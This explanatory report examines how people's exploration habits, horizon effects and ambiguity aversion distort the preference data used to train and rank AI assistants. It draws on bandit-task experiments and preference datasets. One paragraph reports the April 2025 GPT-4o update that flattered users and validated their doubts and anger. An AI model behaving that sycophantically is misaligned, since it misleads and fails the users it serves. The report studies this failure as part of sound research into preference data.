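# How human exploration habits distort long-run data on what people prefer from AI

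## What do records of people's choices and ratings of AI measure?

Preference data are recorded choices, comparisons or ratings from which a system infers what people want. Companies that build AI assistants rely on them because no one can write an exact formula for a good answer to an open-ended request. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers also use preference data to rank finished systems and to decide which updates to release. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive asset, although AI-generated comparisons perform about as well in academic work.

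The people who supply the data are often still finding out what they like. Someone who has used one assistant for a month and another for an afternoon can still say which is better, and that answer is recorded like any other. Psychologists have studied how people choose in this position, mostly with simple repeated games. Judging how far their findings apply to records of AI use takes both measurement and inference. The concepts below come from the psychological and statistical literature, and the newsletter writer in the examples is invented.

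### Exploration and exploitation

Suppose a woman who writes a weekly newsletter can choose from three AI assistants. She has used the first a dozen times, and it usually gives her a usable draft. She has tried the second twice, with one good result, and has never opened the third. If she opens the first because she currently believes it is the best of the three, she is exploiting. If she opens the third partly to learn how good it is, she is exploring. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (Morishita and Suzuki, 2026) illustrates the dilemma between the two with a newcomer to a city who has found a favourite restaurant. She misses good dinners there if she searches too much, but she may never find a better place if she searches too little.

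Exploration can be deliberate or accidental. Morishita and Suzuki separate directed exploration, in which people lean towards the option they know less about, from random exploration, in which choices become more variable and people sometimes pick lower-rated options by chance. How much people give up to explore also varies. *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration in the absence of trade-off* contrasts giving up a known reward for an uncertain one with browsing restaurant reviews, which lets people gather information while giving up almost nothing. The newsletter writer can read about the third assistant in a few minutes, but giving it this week's issue might take up her afternoon.

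Researchers study the dilemma with bandit tasks, in which a person repeatedly picks among options whose average payoffs she must learn by trying them. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and each option is called an "arm". The common laboratory versions offer two to four arms (Witte, Thalmann and Schulz, 2025, *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*), and each payoff varies randomly around the arm's average. In the basic version, the participant sees only the payoff of the arm she picked.

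Regret is the standard measure of how much payoff a person loses by picking worse arms. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the sum, over all arms k, of (μ* − μk) × Tk, where μ* is the average payoff of the best arm, μk is that of arm k, and Tk is the number of times the person chose arm k. Suppose the second assistant would give the writer a usable draft in 70% of weeks, and the familiar first one in 60%. If she writes fifty issues with the first, she gets on average five fewer usable drafts than she would have with the second, and she cannot tell this from her own experience.

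The bandit task fits real assistants imperfectly. In its basic form, each option's average payoff is fixed. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* includes this assumption in its definition, though some laboratory versions let the averages drift. An AI product, however, can change while keeping its name. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, in roughly a year (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

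### Kinds of preference data

Paid annotation is the most controlled source. An annotator reads a request and two answers, then marks which is better, commonly on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Lambert notes that some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, and that developers still reduced the result to a win or loss before training. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset with answers from 17 models, three to five people independently judged each item under written guidelines. People judging code, for example, were told to consider whether it had enough comments. Choices made under such guidelines partly reflect the guidelines. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

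Annotators can also judge answers to their own requests. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, with one answer in each pair written with access to personal details and the other without. The instructions asked which answer they preferred overall and did not present personalisation as desirable.

Volunteers cast the votes on public voting sites, the best known of which is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes, and then learns which models they were. Only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the public ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and the site draws new models after every vote. Visitors can instead choose the two models they want to compare, but Arena keeps those votes for research.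 The ranking therefore uses only comparisons between models that the site chose.

Products also collect feedback during ordinary use. Many chat interfaces place thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer, and some occasionally show two answers and ask the user to pick one. OpenAI used thumbs data as an additional training signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns had looked favourable in small trials before the release. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. The update combined several changes, so it is unclear from this episode how much the thumbs data contributed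 to the problem.

A rating scores a single answer or system without comparing it to another. Ratings or comparisons that the same person makes at several points in time are longitudinal preference data. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes controlled trials in which people use a chatbot for several weeks and fill in questionnaires at intervals. Researchers can then compare people who received different versions of the chatbot. However, some participants drop out, and those who stay know they are being recorded.

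Usage logs record what people do without requiring them to judge anything. They show which model a person opened, which feature she used, and whether she repeated a question or closed the tab. A developer can read each of these acts as a sign of satisfaction or annoyance, but the log doesn't show how a model she didn't open would have done. Logs are the richest longitudinal source because they can cover the same people's ordinary use for years, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that private companies hold most of them.

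### From choices to a reward model

To turn choices into numbers, most developers use a single formula for the probability that a person picks option A over option B:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(vA − vB)))

Here vA and vB are the values of the two options to the person, which no one observes directly, and exp is the exponential function. The number b (zero or more) sets how closely choices follow values. At b = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either option, whatever their values. As b grows, her chance of picking the more valuable option approaches 100%. When b(vA − vB) equals 1, she picks A in about 73% of cases; at 2 she picks it in 88%, and at 3 in 95%. Statisticians call the formula the Bradley–Terry model, and researchers who infer goals from behaviour often call it the Boltzmann or logistic choice model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) outlines one derivation,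 which assumes that each option has a fixed hidden value, that a random disturbance is added to it at the moment of choice, and that the person picks the option with the higher total. If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape, the result is exactly this formula.

The formula uses only the difference between the two values, multiplied by b, so adding ten points to both options changes nothing. A person with a strong preference who chooses carelessly can produce the same percentages as a person with a faint preference who chooses carefully, and we cannot tell them apart from comparisons alone.

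A reward model is a model trained on preference data to predict which output people would prefer. Developers usually build one from a language model, which they modify so that it returns a single score, r, for a request and an answer. They fix b at 1 and let the scores absorb the scale. Training then takes each recorded comparison in turn. The model scores the chosen answer and the rejected one, the formula converts the difference into a probability, and the penalty for that comparison is

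loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

When the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by two. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over the dataset, which raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the score as an absolute measure of worth. The standard loss has no term for who made the choice, when they made it, or how much they had tried beforehand.

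People do contradict themselves, and the formula allows for this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% for answers they had first called "much better" and 59% for "slightly better". For a rough estimate of b(vA − vB), suppose that all pairs are equally hard, that nobody declares a tie, and that each judgement is an independent draw in which the person picks her favoured answer with probability p. Two judgements then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% gives p = 0.8, which corresponds to b(vA − vB) of about 1.4.

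That calculation counts every reversal as noise. But participants could also have reversed their choice because they had learned something about the two answers in the meantime, and ten people over three days are too few to distinguish this from noise. The researchers built their own reward model from only the "much better" judgments. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it may also exclude people who had not yet made up their minds.

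### Two assumptions and three readings

Inferring settled preferences from the formula requires two assumptions. One is that the person already knows how much she values each option, so her errors are only slips. This is more plausible when she compares two short answers on one screen than when she compares two assistants whose quality becomes clear over many tasks. The other is stationarity, meaning that her preferences and way of choosing stay fixed while someone collects the data. Chan and colleagues describe these as the usual assumptions in learning preferences from behaviour. If both hold, the option she picks most often is the one she values most, and more data make the estimate of her preferences more precise.

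A person who is still learning what she likes violates the first assumption and therefore the second. Her choices depend on which options she has already tried and how they turned out, so they change even while her tastes stay the same. An observer who assumes she already knows her preferences can draw the wrong conclusion. Tastes and goals also change. Lambert notes that preferences drift with experience, and that labelling many examples in a row may itself change them. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about months of use, during which a user's circumstances and goals can change while standard training methods treat her preferences as constant.

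If the newsletter writer picks the first assistant over the second in March, her choice may reflect a belief formed from few trials. With the success rates of 60% and 70% used above, and three trials of each assistant, the worse one succeeds more often about 24% of the time, and the two tie another 32% of the time. Her choice may instead reflect an informed preference, meaning what she would prefer after adequate experience of both. For example, she might value the first assistant's style enough to accept more failures.

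In June she switches to the second assistant. Her readership may have changed, so that she now wants terse, technical drafts, or she may have used the second assistant enough to discover that it suited her all along. The log contains the same switch either way, and a developer who wants to serve her in July can rely on the June choice. The difference matters when the developer combines her March choice with those of thousands of other people to estimate what people want. The March choice was right when she made it if her taste or needs have changed since, but it never matched her informed preference if she was still learning which assistant suited her.

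Some records may reflect no preference at all. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers, for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to an exchange in which the user wrote "Hello" and the model offered help. Of 44 large discrepancies on strictly identical exchanges, the researchers judged that 25 involved no real attitude and 14 involved a preference formed on the spot. Because they chose these cases for their inconsistency and classified them by judgement, the proportions are weak evidence about ratings in general.

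Ghafouri and colleagues treat stability over time as one mark of a genuine preference, but it is weaker evidence that the preference is informed. A person who settles on the first assistant they try after a single good draft, and never opens another, will give consistent data for years.

In this report, distortion means a gap between what preference data imply and people's informed preferences. Other standards are defensible. One could treat people's present choices as authoritative, because someone content with a familiar assistant doesn't need a researcher to tell them what they would like better. Informed preferences are also hard to define. No one has established how much experience is enough, and experience can change people's tastes as well as reveal them, so two people who try the same assistants in a different order may end up with different preferences. The right standard depends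 partly on how the data will be used. A company that only wants to forecast which assistant someone will open next week may find no distortion in a record of that person's recent choices.

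## How does the number of choices still to come affect what people pick?

If the newsletter writer plans to stop after one more issue, she has little reason to try the third assistant, because anything she learned about it would come too late to use. If she has a year of issues ahead of her, what she learns from an afternoon's trial could help her with many of them. Psychologists use the term "horizon" for the number of choices a person still expects to make among the same options. A longer horizon makes information more valuable, so a person can sensibly choose differently at different horizons even if her tastes stay the same.

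### The Horizon Task

Wilson and colleagues (2014) designed the Horizon Task to measure this effect. A participant plays a series of short games, each with two slot machines on a screen. Every play gives between 1 and 100 points. One machine averages 40 or 60 points, and the other averages 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points more or less than that. Individual scores vary around each machine's average with a standard deviation of 8 points, so about two thirds fall within 8 points of it. Participants know that the averages stay fixed within a game and that one machine is always better, but they have to find out which.

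The first four plays of each game are forced, meaning the participant has to play whichever machine the computer marks. In equal games, written [2 2], she plays each machine twice. In unequal games, written [1 3], she plays one machine once and the other three times. She then chooses freely, either once or six times, and can see from the start how many free choices she will have by the length of the machines on the screen.

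In an unequal game, she learns more from playing the machine she knows less about. A second payoff from that machine reduces the standard error of her estimate of its average from 8 points to 5.7, while a fourth payoff from the other machine only reduces the standard error from 4.6 to 4.0. If she has six free choices, she can use the extra knowledge from the first in the remaining five, but if she has only one, she can't use it because the game is over.

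Researchers usually compare only the first free choice, because at that point short and long games differ only in how many choices remain. After that, participants decide what they see, and because they mostly play the machine that has paid well, they also learn most about that one. Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, found that the correlation between which machine was better and which one people had played more often was close to zero before the first free choice and clearly positive soon afterwards. The machine that looks worse is then usually also the lesser-known one, so an observer can't easily tell whether a person picked it for information or by chance. Logs of ordinary AI use consist almost entirely of choices like these later ones, since people decide for themselves which assistants to open.

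Directed exploration is how much more often people pick the lesser-known machine in long unequal games than in short ones. Random exploration is how much more often they pick the machine with the lower observed average in long equal games than in short ones, when neither machine offers more information. Comparing long games with short ones removes the effect of stable habits, because some people like unknown odds and others dislike them even when they have only one choice left. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, a drug study that used the same task, treats the short games as a baseline for this reason.

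### An information bonus, measured in points

Researchers summarise the first free choices with a formula. In an unequal game, the probability that a person picks the lesser-known machine is

P(lesser-known) = 1/(1 + exp(−(D + A + S)/σ))

Here D is the observed average of the lesser-known machine minus that of the better-known one. A is the information bonus, the number of points by which the person acts as if the lesser-known machine were better than it looks. S is the person's bias toward the left or right side of the screen, and σ is decision noise. All four are in points. Researchers estimate A, S and σ for each person, separately for short and long games. Directed exploration shows up as a higher A in long games, and random exploration as a higher σ. Equal games have no lesser-known machine, so the equation has no A term.

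Without the side habit, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with 1/σ in place of b and the bonus added to the difference in value. A person with a bonus of 8 points picks the lesser-known machine half the time when it looks 8 points worse. Wilson and colleagues saw this in the long games of their original experiment, where 31 Princeton students each played 320 games. Of the 30 people they analysed, 25 had a bonus that rose with the horizon and 28 had noise that did.

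*The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found both increases in 46 people, with noise slightly more than doubling in long games. Some of those people came from the original experiment, so the result is only partly a replication. The paper's formula divides by √2 × σ instead of σ, so its noise values are smaller than values from the formula above.

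In *Lower Levels of Directed Exploration and Reflective Thinking*, Smith, Taylor and colleagues (2022) tested a larger, separate sample of 416 students and other residents of Tucson, Arizona. The average bonus was −0.7 points in short games and 5.5 points in long ones. Average noise was also higher in long games, rising from 5.0 to 7.6 points in unequal games and from 4.4 to 7.6 in equal ones. The long-game bonus varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points, about twice the average. Each person played only 40 games of each length, so some of that spread must be estimation error.

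*Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* (Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reported a weaker result for directed exploration. Its 82 students picked the lesser-known machine in 51.5% of short games and 54.9% of long ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). They also picked the worse-looking machine more often in long games, 35.5% of the time compared with 28.8% in short ones, and that increase was significant. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026) found clear increases in both measures among 65 students.

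These experiments leave little doubt that both effects exist on average in this task. The random exploration effect has been found more reliably. Directed exploration is harder to detect in a group of a hundred or fewer because people differ so much. Robert Wilson is an author of all these papers, and the participants were mostly students at two American universities, so we know less about how the effects vary across laboratories and populations.

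Whether people explore too much or too little depends on the standard used. In *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues (2025) report that an ideal player would have a bonus of 0 points in short games and 3 in long ones, with no noise. By that standard, the average participant overvalues information when many choices remain. But when Smith and colleagues fitted a curve to their participants' accuracy, it peaked at a long-game bonus of 6.8 points, slightly above the participants' average. Individual participants' bonuses were, on average, 9 points above or below that peak.

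### How one set of tastes can look like two

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose two assistants are equally good for a person who has used one much less than the other. Her decision noise is 8 points at either horizon. When she expects many more choices, her information bonus is +8 points, and she picks the lesser-known assistant with probability 1/(1 + exp(−8/8)), or about 73%. When she expects no further choices, her bonus is −4 points, so she leans away from the lesser-known assistant and picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(4/8)), or about 38%.

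An analyst who leaves out the bonus has to attribute both rates to how much she values the assistants. He concludes from the long-horizon choices that the lesser-known assistant is worth 8 points more to her than the other, and from the short-horizon choices that it is worth 4 points less. She has neither preference, but more data of the same kind will only make him more confident in both.

Pooling the two sets of choices does not solve the problem. If half the records come from each horizon, she picks the lesser-known assistant in about 55% of them, and the analyst infers a mild preference for it. If only a tenth come from the long horizon, the rate is 41% and the analyst infers the opposite preference. The switch happens when about 35% of the records are long-horizon ones, so the direction of the inferred preference depends on the mix of situations in the dataset, even though her view of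 the assistants does not change.

Real averages give a smaller gap than these round numbers. When the two machines look equally good, the formula gives 67% in long games and 46% in short ones, using the mean bonus and noise that Smith and colleagues report for unequal games.

A change in noise causes a different error. Suppose she knows both assistants equally well, so that no bonus applies, and one is worth 8 points more to her. With noise of 4 points she picks the better one 88% of the time, and with noise of 8 points 73% of the time. With b fixed at 1, a developer would infer a score difference of 2 from the first rate and 1 from the second. The ranking stays the same, but her preference looks half as strong when she expects to keep choosing. In a combined dataset, people with long horizons would then appear to have weaker preferences than they do.

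### Is the extra variability really random?

A preference model relies on noise averaging out over many choices. But if people's apparent lapses follow a pattern that researchers haven't noticed, averaging will preserve the pattern, and it may end up in the estimate of what people like.

Wang and Wilson tested this by showing people the same game twice, several minutes apart, without telling them. The forced plays and their payoffs were identical both times. If a participant's choice depended entirely on what was on the screen, she would choose the same way in both games. If she picked the worse-looking machine purely by chance, the two choices would be independent. Someone who picks that machine 30% of the time would then choose differently in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, of repeated pairs. In every condition, participants changed their choices more often than the first explanation predicts and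 less often than the second.

Wang and Wilson fitted a model with both kinds of noise and estimated that at least 14% of the variability came from the stimulus, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%. Up to 86% was random only in the sense that it did not repeat when the same game was repeated. Some of this remainder could still have definite causes, such as where a person was looking or what had happened in the previous game. In tests on simulated data, the method also underestimated the stimulus-driven noise, recovering only about two thirds of its true standard deviation. If the same shortfall applies to the human data, the stimulus-driven share would be nearer 26%.

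In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict choices in the Horizon Task, using data from 1,392 people and about 1.27 million trials. They wanted to see whether a more flexible model could find patterns that the standard formula misses. The networks predicted behaviour better overall than the standard formula, but they still predicted long-horizon choices less well than short-horizon ones, so the extra variability is unlikely to be merely a product of an oversimplified formula. However, the networks could use only what the experimenters recorded, so the effects of an unrecorded cause, such as wandering attention, would still look like chance.

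The variability may also come from people giving less weight to payoffs when they have time to explore. Feng and colleagues used response times to test whether people decide on less evidence or whether observed payoffs have less influence on the evidence relative to its noise, because both would produce the same choices. In long games, the influence of payoffs fell by about 35%, while the amount of evidence people required fell by only about 7%. Wang and Wilson's data fit this account, because stimulus-driven and random noise grew in roughly the same proportion, as they would if the influence of payoffs had shrunk. If something similar happens with AI systems, people who expect to keep choosing would respond less to quality differences they have already noticed.

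In the Horizon Task, some of what people repeated was a reaction to details of the display that had nothing to do with which machine paid more on average. If we treat agreement as preference and disagreement as noise in retests of AI preferences, such as the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, we could mistake similar reactions for preferences.

### Differences between people

Phelps and colleagues found that 157 adults aged 65 to 74 explored differently from 141 adults aged 18 to 30. The older group had a lower information bonus in both short and long games, though both groups raised it in long games. The two groups had similar noise in short games, but the older group added less in long ones. The older group still did about as well, picking the better machine 76% of the time, against 75% for the younger group. The study tested each person at only one age, so it can't separate the effect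 of ageing from differences between generations. The older group had also spent about three more years in education.

If this carries over to AI products, older users would try a new assistant fewer times than younger users, even if both groups would like it equally well. A developer could then wrongly conclude that older users like it less.

The links with anxiety and depression are weak. Smith and colleagues found somewhat less directed exploration in people with more symptoms of depression or more anxiety at the time of testing, though most participants' symptoms were below clinical levels. Directed exploration is the long-game bonus minus the short-game bonus, so a person can score low either because she seeks little information in long games or because she already favours the unknown machine in short ones, where learning about it cannot help her. Most of the link came from the short-game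 bonus, which rose slightly with symptoms (correlations of 0.11 for depression and 0.14 for anxiety). The long-game bonus was almost unrelated to either. The study therefore doesn't show that anxious people avoid trying new things.

Sadeghiyeh and colleagues found the same pattern in people who strongly prefer money now to more money later. This impatience had a correlation of −0.30 with directed exploration, as one would expect, since the benefits of exploring come later. But the correlation again came from short games, in which impatient people picked the lesser-known machine more often. In long games, impatience was unrelated to choosing the lesser-known machine. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues suggest that impatient people may also be more inclined to take risks, but they did not measure this.

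Reflective thinking was more clearly linked to behaviour in the task. In the study by Smith and colleagues, people who scored higher on reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers had less decision noise at both horizons, and differences in IQ did not explain this. They also earned slightly larger bonuses in long games. Such people would look more decisive in preference data, even if they cared no more than others about the difference between two options.

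The bonus and the noise can also change independently. Zajkowski and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to temporarily suppress activity in the right frontopolar cortex, an area at the front of the brain. Compared with stimulation at a control site, this reduced the long-game bonus by about 4.8 points and left noise unchanged. An analyst therefore can't infer one from the other.

We can be less sure that any of these differences would reappear outside the task. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues warn that laboratory tasks meant to measure exploration seem to have no common factor, so someone who explores a lot in one may not in another. Witte and colleagues are more optimistic that models can measure exploration across tasks, but they found no link with personality.

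### Annotators and subscribers

This last part is inferred from laboratory results. A paid annotator who judges a single pair of answers may never use either model again. This is like a game with one free choice, except that she can see both answers before she picks. A subscriber deciding which assistant to open learns only about the one she opens, and she may expect to make the same choice hundreds of times. She may therefore pick an assistant partly to learn about it, which the annotator has little reason to do.

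If the laboratory effects carry over, a new subscriber's choices would overstate how much she likes an unfamiliar model and follow quality less closely than the annotator's judgements. As the end of her subscription approached, she would drift back towards familiar models, which would look like a change of taste in the log. A developer who pooled the two people's data would be mixing choices made partly to explore with judgements of quality. Records of who chose what do not show how long each person expected to go on choosing, so the developer would have no direct way to adjust for this.

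Several things could weaken or reverse these effects. One play of a slot machine takes about a second, while trying an assistant properly can take an afternoon, and if a trial takes long enough, the time spent could cancel the bonus for exploring. Subscribers rarely know how many choices they have left. Updates also make old lessons less useful, so a lesson may stay valid for far fewer choices than a subscriber expects to make. Not all annotators have short horizons, since some work through hundreds of items from the same few models.

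No published experiment appears to have tested whether the horizon changes which AI systems people choose. Researchers could adapt the Horizon Task to test this. People would complete one piece of work with one assistant and three with another. Researchers would then tell half of them to expect one more piece and the other half to expect six more, and compare which assistant each group picks next.

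## When do people avoid options they know little about?

In the long games of the Horizon Task, people on average lean towards the machine they know less about. In single bets, people often avoid the option they know less about, and some experiments with repeated choices have found the same. If this avoidance carries over to AI assistants, the newsletter writer may keep passing over the third assistant because she doesn't know how good it is, even though she has no reason to think it is bad.

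### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. Ellsberg asked people whether they preferred bet 1 or bet 2, and then whether they preferred bet 3 or bet 4.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
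|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. Bet 1 wins on exactly 30 of the 90 balls, and bet 4 on exactly 60. Bet 2 could win on anywhere from 0 to 60 balls, and bet 3 on 30 to 90.

These two preferences contradict each other if a person is picking the bet she thinks is more likely to win. If she gives red, black and yellow the probabilities R, B and Y, then preferring bet 1 to bet 2 means that R > B. Preferring bet 4 to bet 3 means that B + Y > R + Y, which simplifies to B > R. No set of probabilities satisfies both conditions, so an observer couldn't work out her beliefs from her choices. Changing the value she places on $100 doesn't remove the contradiction, because all four bets offer the same two outcomes.

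Economists call a bet risky if its odds are known and ambiguous if they are not. Ambiguity aversion is a reluctance to choose ambiguous bets. Ellsberg suggested that people with this reluctance act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates. He questioned people informally and did not run a controlled experiment. But several of them, including L. J. Savage, kept to their choices after he showed them that those choices broke axioms Savage had written.

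Ellsberg also used a pair of urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People were slightly less reluctant to bet on the unknown urn after seeing a sample of two or four balls from it, evenly split between the colours. They would still pay much less for that bet than for the same bet on the known urn.

Controlled experiments have since found ambiguity aversion, but under narrower conditions. In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) gave 501 people a choice between a bag of known colours and a bag of unknown ones. Each person faced only one kind of bet, with real money at stake. When the known bag offered a 50% chance of winning €20, 39% of people chose the unknown bag. When it offered a 10% chance of the same prize, 58% did. People who stood to lose €20 did not avoid the unknown bag on average,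 whether the known chance of losing was 50% or 10%.

Even for the 50% chance of winning, the aversion was mild. Kocher and colleagues found that the median person considered the unknown bag as good as a known 48% chance. For about 63% of people in this condition, the equivalent known chance was too close to 50% for the method to distinguish them from someone indifferent to ambiguity. A usable draft from an assistant is also a fairly likely gain, so this condition is probably the most relevant to the newsletter writer. The 10% result suggests that she might prefer the unknown assistant for a task at which her usual one nearly always failed.

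### What unknown odds are worth when people can choose again

For someone who dislikes unknown odds, they have only a drawback in a single bet. When people can choose repeatedly, unknown odds also have a benefit, because people can keep an option that turns out well and drop one that doesn't.

Suppose the writer's familiar assistant gives her a usable draft in 60% of weeks. As far as she knows, the third assistant is equally likely to have a success rate of 40% or 80%. For a single issue, her chance of a usable draft is 60% with either assistant. If she has two issues to write, she can give the first to the third assistant and use it again only if the draft is usable. Her chance is still 60% on the first issue but rises to 64% on the second, because a success makes the higher rate twice as likely as the lower one. Over many issues, she could learn the third assistant's rate and would end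 up with either 80% from it or 60% from the familiar one. That averages 70%, ten percentage points more than she would get by never trying the third assistant.

In *Shunning uncertainty*, Trautmann and Zeckhauser (2013) tested whether people see this benefit. Students filled one bag with five red and five black poker chips. Then, blindfolded, they filled another with ten chips from a box that held equal numbers of both colours. This made it hard to suspect that anyone had rigged the unknown bag. Students won €10 for correctly guessing the colour of a chip drawn from the bag of their choice. When they could bet only once, 7 of 31 (23%) chose the unknown bag.

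Other students had to pick a bag and bet on it twice, with the first chip going back into the bag before the second draw. With the known bag, they learned nothing from the first draw. With the unknown bag, a student who saw a red chip and then bet on red would win 54.5% of the time, so the two bets were worth €10.45 on average, compared with €10 for the known bag. A version with four chips per bag raised this to about €11.20. Across both versions, 23 of 68 students (34%) chose the unknown bag, although it was now the better bet. The groups are too small to show whether the chance to learn made any difference. Of the 23 who chose the unknown bag, 9 then bet against the colour they had just seen.

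These students may have disliked the unknown bag enough to give up 45 cents, but many probably didn't notice there was anything to learn. More than doubling the value of what they could learn did not make the unknown bag more popular.

### Games with hundreds of choices

People can't explore much in two draws. In *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011) analysed about 500 choices from each of 62 people in a bandit task with six options. Each choice could win money, lose money or do neither, with up to 2 Swiss francs at stake. The odds occasionally changed abruptly and without warning.

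The researchers used a statistical learner to estimate how uncertain each participant should be about each option, given what she had seen. They then compared three ways of valuing an option: its expected payoff alone, that payoff plus the uncertainty, and that payoff minus the uncertainty. Subtracting the uncertainty (an ambiguity penalty) predicted people's choices best, and adding it (a bonus for exploring) predicted them worst. The penalty also gave the best fit in a second experiment with 30 people.

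In *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More* (2012), the same two researchers looked again at the original 62 people. A person can be unsure about an option because she has rarely tried it, or because she suspects it has changed since she last did. To capture the second kind of uncertainty, the researchers added a bonus for options that had probably just changed. For 95% of participants, this bonus alone predicted choices better than the ambiguity penalty alone, and for 82%, the two together did better still. Most people therefore avoided options they had little evidence about but sought out options whose odds they thought had changed.

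Avoiding options they know little about may be a sensible way for people to play. In computer simulations of the game, players with an ambiguity penalty earned more than those with an exploration bonus or those who ignored uncertainty. Players who combined the penalty with the bonus for change earned the most. Learning about an option is less useful when the odds keep jumping, because the information soon goes out of date.

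In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, Abir and colleagues showed 194 participants four tables, each with two decks of cards in two colours. On each turn, a participant chose between two of the tables and turned over a card. After an unpredictable number of turns, she had to say for each table which deck had more cards of a given colour, and she earned $0.25 for each correct answer. She earned nothing while exploring, so the only reason to pick a table was to learn about it.

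People usually picked the table they knew less about. But when they knew very little about both tables, which happened on about 22% of turns, they preferred the one they knew slightly better. The researchers suggest that this preference saves mental effort. They could not test that directly, because the most uncertain turns were also the hardest.

People who avoided uncertainty more on these hard turns did slightly better in the final test, but they also sought it out more on other turns. Among people who sought it out equally on other turns, those who avoided it more on the hard turns did worse. So avoidance on hard turns probably hinders learning somewhat.

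### Time pressure

People who choose in a hurry have less time to work out what they don't know. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* (Wu, Schulz and colleagues, 2022), 99 people played 40 rounds of a bandit task, making 20 choices among four options in each round. They had unlimited time in some rounds and 400 milliseconds per choice in others.

With unlimited time, people acted as if an option were 0.26 points better for each point of uncertainty (one standard deviation) in their estimate of its payoff. Under a 400-millisecond time limit, this bonus fell to 0.16. People also repeated their previous choice more often, even after it had paid badly, and their choices followed expected payoffs less closely. Time pressure therefore weakened people's interest in uncertain options without making them avoid those options. People rating AI answers would have far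 more time than this. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which time pressure made people more willing to choose uncertain options.

### Why the results differ

Whether people avoid options they know little about depends partly on the person. In a two-option task with sudden changes in payoff, 56 people ranged from seeking uncertain options to avoiding them, and the average was close to zero, leaning slightly towards avoidance. Their leanings were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.49 between sessions on different days. *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2022) used six waves of questions about financial markets and climate change in a broad population sample, and also found that attitudes to ambiguity varied widely between people but stayed stable over time. A small experiment can therefore find seeking or avoidance depending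 on who takes part.

Habit can also be mistaken for ambiguity aversion, because a person who repeats her last choice will keep picking options she knows well. In the two-option task, the tendency to repeat predicted people's choices far better than uncertainty did, and leaving habit out of the model inflated the apparent effect of uncertainty. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts checked for habit in their own data and report that the ambiguity penalty remained.

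They attribute the conflict between their results and those of other laboratories mainly to the stakes. In their game, people could lose money by choosing a poorly known option, whereas in many others they risked little by exploring. One result from Kocher and colleagues fits this explanation, since only 34% of people chose the unknown bag when they had an even chance of winning or losing €10. But people who could only lose did not avoid the unknown bag, and participants in the card experiment avoided uncertainty on some turns when no money was at risk.

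The number of choices left doesn't fully explain when people avoid options they know little about either. It changes people's behaviour in the Horizon Task, but people in the six-option game still avoided unfamiliar options when they had hundreds of choices. None of these experiments varied possible losses, changing payoffs and overall uncertainty together. Several conditions make avoidance more likely, but we can't yet predict whether people will seek or avoid unfamiliar options in a new setting, such as choosing an AI system.

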